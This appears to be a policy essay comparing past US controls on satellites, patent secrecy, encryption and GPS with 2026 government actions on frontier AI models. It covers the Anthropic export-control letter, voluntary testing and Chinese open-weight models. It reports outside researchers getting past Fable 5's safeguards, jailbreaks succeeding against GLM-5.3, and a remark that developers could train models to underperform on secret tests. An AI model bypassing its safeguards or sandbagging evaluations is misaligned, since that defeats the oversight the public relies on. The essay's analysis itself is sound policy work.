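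Most American satellite companies said that the change hurt them, but how much market share they lost because of it is disputed. Comparing their share before and after 1999 can't settle the question, because European manufacturers were already improving and demand fell soon afterwards, when the telecommunications boom ended. Market share is also volatile in this industry. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order is worth five percentage points.

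Some customers switched suppliers specifically to avoid the American rules, which is better evidence. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, sold satellites without American parts so that buyers could launch them on Chinese rockets without permission from Washington. This shows that American companies lost some sales because of the rules, but not that the rules caused most of the decline.

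The defence establishment eventually supported release. In April 2012 the Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that the dual-use list gave them enough information about who was using satellite parts and where. They had designed controls for that list that would be looser for allies but still guard against sales to hostile countries. Their main recommendation, as summarized by the Satellite Industry Association, was to return authority over satellite licensing to the executive branch. Congress did this in a law that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013, but it kept a ban on exports to China.

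On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Dept to License Export of Satellites* (2014) announced new rules for licensing satellite exports through the Commerce Department. Most of the rules took effect on 10 November, more than 15 years after satellites had gone back to the munitions list. Some of the more sensitive satellites stayed on that list.

The political contest explanation fits best. Companies in the encryption dispute had so much support in Congress that a bill threatened to take away the executive's power to restrict exports, whereas in the satellite dispute Congress took away the executive's power to relax export restrictions. Satellite makers had fewer allies than software companies, and as Leung notes, aerospace firms depended on government contracts. Writing the satellite restriction into a statute also helped it last, because loosening it required a new law,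 while officials could loosen the encryption rules by changing a regulation.

European companies were selling satellites the whole time, but this foreign supply did not force a quick release. Substitution is a slightly better explanation, because in 2012 officials had a narrower set of controls ready before they lifted the old ones. But Commerce had already licensed satellites under the dual-use list in the 1990s, so the main change was that Congress was willing to trust that system again.

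### Secrecy orders in force today

Most secrecy orders last much longer than the ones on encryption that the government withdrew in 1978. An order runs for a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it indefinitely. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports that 6,543 orders were in force by February 2026. That is more than at the end of 1958, when 6,149 were in force after a steep rise in the early Cold War.

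The number of invention secrecy orders in force keeps growing, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Over the five fiscal years to September 2024, agencies imposed 674 new orders and lifted 81. More than half of the new orders, 356, came in the last of those years, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force.

Few of the recent orders fall on inventors who are neither government employees nor contractors. Officials call these "John Doe" orders. They imposed none in fiscal 2024, and Hansen counts 18 in fiscal 2025. Most other inventors under orders work for the government or sell to it, and they have less reason to complain.

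Some secrecy orders stay in force after the information they cover is declassified. The House committee describes one on radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, after the manufacturer had pointed out several commercial uses, but the order on the patent application remained in force until February 1975. An agency has to act to lift an order and gains very little by doing so.

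### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

The Second World War provides the best evidence of the harm done by secrecy orders. The Patent Office made about one in 25 applications secret, then lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure their effects.

Gross found 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 affected applications in the records of three agencies. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared them with other patents in the same technical class and filing year, and separately tracked 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but not restricted. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project, because the government kept those secret after the war.

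Companies that had a large share of their wartime patent applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small companies and from those without a wartime research contract, which had no government customer for their work. Gross can't tell for certain whether these companies invented less or just applied for fewer patents.

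The effect on other inventors was harder to measure, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited these over one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year, so simply comparing the two groups would make secrecy look good for innovation. Gross instead compared inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. Secrecy might have lasted five years for an application from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945.

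Among companies and inventors without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, after allowing for the pattern among comparable patents. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The difference appeared in inventions from three or four years later and then faded. Longer secrecy therefore seems to have reduced one generation of follow-on work, but inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

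American patents did not list citations until February 1947, so citation counts leave out earlier follow-on work. Gross checked his result by tracing new technical words from patent titles and found a similar pattern. He also searched the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, which included about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents.

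The secrecy orders seem to have kept information out of print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in books once secrecy ended in 1945. This is good evidence that the orders limited public knowledge, but weak evidence that they kept enemies from learning the same things through spies or their own research.

Before the mass release of 1945, radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography were under the same law as nuclear energy. By the end of that year, fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions. For most technologies the danger had ended with the war, but officials expected the atomic bomb to matter in the next one.

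### Bottlenecks, scandals and missing users

A physical bottleneck, a scandal or other shock, and a shortage of civilian users help explain why control lasted or returned in these cases, but none is enough alone.

| Case | Physical bottleneck | Civilian users | Shock that favoured control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Fissile material | Almost none in 1946 | The atomic bomb and Soviet spying | Lasting control, with licensed companies from 1954 |
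| Communications satellites | Few manufacturers | Few direct buyers | The launch inquiries in China | Control returned in 1999 and mostly ended in 2014 |
| Secrecy orders | Usually none | Few | Wars | Mass release in 1945, then lasting orders |
| Encryption exports | None | Millions | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Release, and control did not return |
| Civilian GPS | Satellites owned by the government | Millions | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Release, and control did not return |
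| Satellite images | Few suppliers at first, many later | Companies, journalists and researchers | The Iran war of 2026 | Release, then new limits by request |

A bottleneck makes lasting control possible, which is why people who want to control AI often look to its computing hardware. But a government may still choose not to use one. The United States owned every GPS satellite and still stopped degrading the civilian signal.

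Shocks matter most when officials still have something to control. The 1998 inquiries into satellite launches led to a tough law because satellites were large, rare objects that needed a licence to leave the country. The attacks of 2001 were a far greater shock, but they did not lead to a similar law on strong encryption software because copies were already all over the world. The spying revelations of 1946 and the 1998 inquiries also had a lasting effect because Congress passed a law in response to each.

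The shortage of civilian users is partly a result of control. Before 1954 no company could own a reactor, so no owners could lobby for looser rules. An inventor under a secrecy order can't gain customers who would miss the product. The encryption rules, by contrast, did not restrict domestic sales, and each year more people had a reason to oppose them. A government that restricts a technology early and completely may therefore face little opposition later, even if the restriction does a lot of harm.

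## How the US government has used its existing powers on frontier AI

The US government restricted frontier AI late and only in part. It first forced a company to withdraw a model in June 2026, after the company had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Congress had passed no law for deciding which AI models are safe to release. Officials instead adapted laws on industrial mobilization, exports and government purchasing, and sometimes asked companies to cooperate voluntarily.

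| Date | Measure | Trigger | Legal power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Duty to report on powerful models | Concern about future models | Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Export licences for closed model weights | Fear that rivals would obtain them | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce announced its end in May 2025 |
| February to March 2026 | Anthropic named a supply-chain risk | Its refusal to allow two uses | Procurement law | Still in court in mid-June |
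| 2 June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos | None that binds companies | In force, with the details secret |
| 12 June 2026 | Licence requirement for Mythos and Fable | A reported way around Fable's safeguards | Export Control Reform Act | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| 26 June 2026 | Limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | The same worry about hacking | None; officials asked | OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks |

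### Reporting and model weights, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. According to the Cairo Review, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department then started work on permanent reporting rules.

The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip might perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about nine and a half months to reach that total. The order gave officials information, but they could not block a release even if a company reported alarming results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

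In January 2025, just before Biden left office, Commerce went further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights under export control for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The rule used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempted models whose weights were already public.

Accounts of how the rule ended differ. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a Commerce Department announcement dated 13 May 2025, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Officials said at the time that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". When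 they wanted to restrict a model a year later, the dual-use list no longer had a category that covered one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not accept that a supplier could rule out lawful uses. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, but then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

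The two measures rest on nearly opposite claims. An order under the Act would have compelled Anthropic to supply its models on the grounds that they were essential. Procurement law lets officials exclude a supplier that poses a supply-chain risk, defined as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly, which makes them hard to describe as sabotage.

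Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates the designation to February, while Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, date it to March, probably because officials announced it before formally notifying the company. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court in mid-June. Rozenshtein calls it "legally dubious". By late June the Pentagon was looking for other suppliers.

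The government kept using some of Anthropic's work. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos, the company's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act's best-known power lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. The government still pays, but a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. Other parts of the Act let officials allocate scarce materials and facilities, finance new production, and demand information from industry. The 2023 reporting duty was based on the power to demand information. The original law also allowed the government to seize property, but that power expired in the 1950s.

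The Act would easily cover an order for more of what Anthropic already sells. It is much less certain that it would cover an order for the same model without the two restrictions. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never offered unrestricted use as a service. The government could have replied that the model was identical and that only a contract clause prevented unrestricted use.

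If the model's training made it refuse certain tasks, the government would have needed Anthropic to retrain it. That looks more like ordering a new product, which the company's engineers might decline to build. No court has ruled on any of this, because the Pentagon did not carry out the threat.

The Act is also mainly a way for the government to obtain things, so officials who want to keep a model from the public need to use another law.

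### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find software vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky. About 200 firms had access by June. Meanwhile, the White House drafted an executive order on such models, withdrew it in late May, and issued a slightly modified version on 2 June. In the draft, the White House had asked for access up to 90 days before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, a commentary on the order, notes that the final text reduced this to 30 days and that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

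As Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, and *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* describe it, the system works like this:

1. National security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer may give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

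The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can share software vulnerabilities and fixes. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The president gave up little by including that provision because, as a separate article in Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute, and the order did not invoke one.

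### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department found a statute it could use. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. A person close to the company said the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in Dawn.

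Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", anywhere. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

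An individual is a "foreign person" if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French bank clerk in Paris and a Canadian student in Boston, but not a French citizen with a green card. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's status in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem.

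Export rules also affected Americans in the 1990s, when most Netscape users ended up with the weaker browser meant for foreigners, but this time Americans lost the product entirely. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access and had no contractual remedy.

### Was the danger serious?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, the company refused, and the letter was a reluctant last resort.

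Anthropic said the bypass revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them. In one case, the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

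Anthropic wanted its product back, but these are specific claims that the government could have checked and rebutted, and the government published no evidence of its own. If the claims are right, the reported bypass did little harm by itself. Officials might still have worried about the next one, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and outsiders had got past some of those safeguards within days.

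Commerce reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities, so some people suspected retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the original warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and officials lifted the controls within three weeks, which a government whose main aim was to ruin the company would not have done. The public evidence does not establish whether the controls were retaliation.

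### The models come back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also records Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, while Fable 5 stayed off. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the technology. They could name and vet every organization that had Mythos 5, but could not do the same for the general public.

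Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, computing power for government research, and its reports on hackers before publishing them. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

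So the government replaced a broad restriction with narrower protections, as it had with GPS. The agencies spent years preparing for the GPS change, whereas Commerce and Anthropic worked out theirs in under three weeks.

### Why treating use as an export was new

People who use Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but they never receive the model's weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and cloud companies relied on this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

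Lutnick's letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the older concept of a *deemed export*. If an American engineer shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule applies to releasing "technology" or source code. Giving foreign employees a model's weights probably counts as a release, but answering a foreign customer's question probably doesn't, because the answer doesn't reveal how the model works.

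The government's best counterargument rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet finished programs are exempt from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is a good argument about the rules as written but a weaker one about risk, since distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing source code.

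Another of Rozenshtein's theories is that a model's answers are the export. Working instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. But Lutnick restricted whole models, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets and homework. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point the two sides disputed.

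The letter was also unusually broad for its type. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, and has often done so for chip sales to China. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used it before.

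Lawmakers asked the Commerce Department whether it had skipped the consultation and public notice that this second provision requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

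A court might have resolved some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left a judge with much less reason to rule on them. The *Progressive* case and Bernstein's encryption lawsuit had also lost their urgency once the government stopped enforcing the restrictions. If Commerce sends another such letter, the recipient will face the same uncertainty and probably a similar deadline.

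### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI never received a letter, but on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as officials had asked. It had shared the partners' names with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks. It also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

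OpenAI's consent was formally voluntary, like Planet Labs' decision to withhold pictures of the Middle East. But OpenAI had just seen officials take its closest competitor's best product off the market. It may also have agreed with officials about the risk, or wanted their goodwill for other reasons, so its consent is only weak evidence that it feared the same treatment. It is stronger evidence that officials could influence a release without the June order's 30-day access period, because they could also affect who received the model after testing.

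### Is this a licensing system?

The administration denies that this amounts to licensing. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, the testing is voluntary, and officials present the letter to Anthropic as an emergency measure against a particular risk. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he said that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. The word "approve" suggests that the company needed the government's permission, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary testing.

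Critics on both the right and the left have concluded that licensing exists in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the order is in effect an involuntary preapproval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) also described it as licensing in practice.

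NYU Stern's analysis of the order itself is more cautious. It takes the disclaimer seriously but notes that a future mandatory system would need just such a government test for dangerous models. The Cairo Review's phrase "state access without formal state control" described the order accurately on 2 June but was out of date ten days later.

For 18 days, Anthropic legally needed a licence to offer its main product to most of the world. It is harder to tell whether other developers now need permission in practice, because that depends on what happens to a company that refuses a request. Anthropic is the clearest example so far. According to Sacks, officials asked first, Anthropic refused, and the letter followed. One case can't establish a rule, especially when the company was already feuding with the administration, but other companies would be rash to ignore it.

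The critics also disagree about what is wrong. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objects to an arbitrary system that acts after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly argued days before the letter that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The James Madison Institute worries about the power itself. It fears that if a company can't earn money from a model until officials clear it, an administration can demand almost anything in return, including limits on what the model may say.

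### The secret framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Large AI companies had read it. Open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

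The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September, the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. That month, the government also reached an agreement with the group about producing records. The White House cyber office still declined to release the key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

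There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a foreign government could learn which hacking techniques most worry American officials. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which models the framework covers, or whether a participating company may still share its model with a foreign government's testers. Conner found both points unclear in October. Uncertainty about the encryption rules made software companies overcautious in the 1990s, and uncertainty about the framework could do the same to a small AI developer who has never seen it.

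The government's main testers may also have lost some independence. They work for a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer supervision could make the government's decisions faster and more consistent than they were in June. But if the White House delays a model after a secret test, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model failed or the company had displeased the president's staff.

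## How far the precedents carry over to AI

Two recent articles use the older cases as guides to AI and give different advice. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write that controls on encryption failed because people can copy software at almost no cost. They expect the same problem with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They also conclude from GPS that even allies will build their own version of a service that one state can cut off.

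Porteous and Kaplan draw a more favourable lesson from GPS. They think broad restrictions are useful while a technology is new but should eventually give way to targeted denial. For AI, this would mean checking who customers are, refusing to serve identified bad actors and monitoring use at the point of access.

The encryption lesson is a little too simple, because the American export rules slowed the use of strong encryption even after the methods were public. A control on AI could also have an effect even if many people got around it. The GPS lesson needs care too, because doubts about American promises were only one motive for Galileo and BeiDou. But AI has already raised similar doubts. After the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

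### A service, a file or a scarce material?

Which precedent applies depends on which part of frontier AI a government is trying to control:

| Part of frontier AI | Closest precedent | What a government can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, which runs on its provider's computers | The GPS signal | Make the provider cut off users at once | Stop other countries from building a rival |
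| Open-weight model | Published encryption code | Delay publication, or restrict use by companies it regulates | Recall the copies |
| Chips and data centres | Fissile material | License sales and inspect large sites | Stop people from copying a finished model |

A developer makes a closed model open by publishing its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. That permanence also attracts honest users, who can run open models privately without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue them.

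### How close are the foreign models?

Cutting off a closed model achieves little if the user can get an equivalent one elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights later that month. AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, quickly examined how well the model could hack and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

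One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the last step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

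The other test was a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times.

These results probably overstate how much the closed models would help an ordinary attacker, because the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

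The assessment was out of date within about two months. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and at first gave access only to selected security partners. By late September its weights were public, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to do this only five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

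Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about such models. Other testers broadly agree with them, though. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable of hacking. The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model, but still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

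Estimates of the overall gap depend on what people measure. In its July analysis, AISI put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on a broader range of abilities, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. Mozilla estimated four months in a September report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

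A foreign model several months behind the newest one may be adequate for a criminal who wants to attack a badly maintained network, but the lag could matter a great deal to an army whose opponent has the newest model. Whether a foreign product is an adequate substitute therefore depends on the buyer.

### Distillation and American users of Chinese models

Some of this foreign supply may depend on American models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide a user's location (House Homeland Security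 Committee, 2026).

If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, restricting access to American models would slow Chinese developers as well as ordinary users. That would be a stronger argument for control than officials had for controlling encryption, which foreign programmers could build from published papers. But it's uncertain how much distillation contributes. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that one American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

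Restricting distillation may not be decisive, as hacking ability shows. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's poor results on the exploit test. Z.ai instead let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model that learns from practice depends less on American models. Still, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A restriction that widens the gap by a few months has some effect, even if it can't stop the technology from spreading.

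Chinese models also have many customers inside the United States. The House investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The committee has reason to stress the danger because it wants the government to act against these models, but the firms do use them in their businesses. This use is much better evidence of foreign availability than the 1990s surveys of encryption products, which relied largely on brochures. If Washington makes American models harder to get or less dependable, some American customers can switch to Chinese ones.

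In the 1990s the software industry mostly united against export controls, but American companies are now divided over open-weight AI models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to defend access to them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then published a statement in favour of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that both were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. The political contest explanation would predict that controls last longer when the industry is divided, especially when some of its leading firms sell closed models.

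### How long can control of a fixed capability last?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year, $59 in two years and less than $5 in three.

The rate at which costs fall varies a lot by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two sets of mathematics problems, one of which became 24.5 times cheaper to solve each year and the other only 3.23 times. At the slower rate, the cost falls about 10-fold in two years instead of 169-fold. The paper also cites an older Epoch AI estimate that costs fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

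These figures are for running a model. The cost of training one falls more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years, before counting any improvement in chips.

This is a problem for rules that cover only models above a fixed amount of computing, as the US reporting duty of 2023 did. If a model needs just over 10²⁶ operations, the rule applies, but two years later a developer could build an equally capable one with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and not have to report it. The rule would still cover the largest new models, so it works better for monitoring the most advanced models than for containing a particular ability.

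A control on a fixed capability therefore weakens in two stages. It first stops restricting well-funded users, once someone publishes an equally good model, which recently took about five months for hacking. It then stops restricting almost everyone else, as the cost of running such models falls to a level they can afford. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It measured general abilities, so a dangerous skill could take longer to reach home computers.

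A lead of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable open model. However, AI may be finding vulnerabilities faster than organizations can fix them.

A delay is also more useful when a defence can be ready before it ends. Software companies can repair many flaws within months. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a five-month delay would help much less, because developing and distributing a vaccine would probably take longer.

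This supports Porteous and Kaplan's view that broad restrictions can work as an interim measure, but for AI the interim is now very short. Selective Availability lasted for most of a decade, and the Joint Staff's working groups took 14 months to plan for its end. If an agency took that long to prepare a substitute control for an AI model, the model might no longer be worth restricting by the time the control was ready.

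### Why the leading edge is easier to control

The falling price of old capabilities is much weaker evidence of who can build the best model at a given time, because that cost is rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers serving customers as well as training models. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

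Few countries can keep up in frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run it, and the 50 top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. By comparison, the nuclear goods that governments control through a suppliers' group have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

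By this measure, AI chips are a better bottleneck than nuclear equipment. Even China's leading developers are short of them. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it did not have enough computing capacity (Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

But the comparison with fissile material weakens because Moonshot could still publish the weights and leave others to find the chips. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a model needs an enormous cluster only once, for training. After that, anyone with the file can copy it and run it on far less hardware. Scarce chips limit who can train the best models and how many customers a developer can serve, but they do much less to stop a small group from running one copy of a published model.

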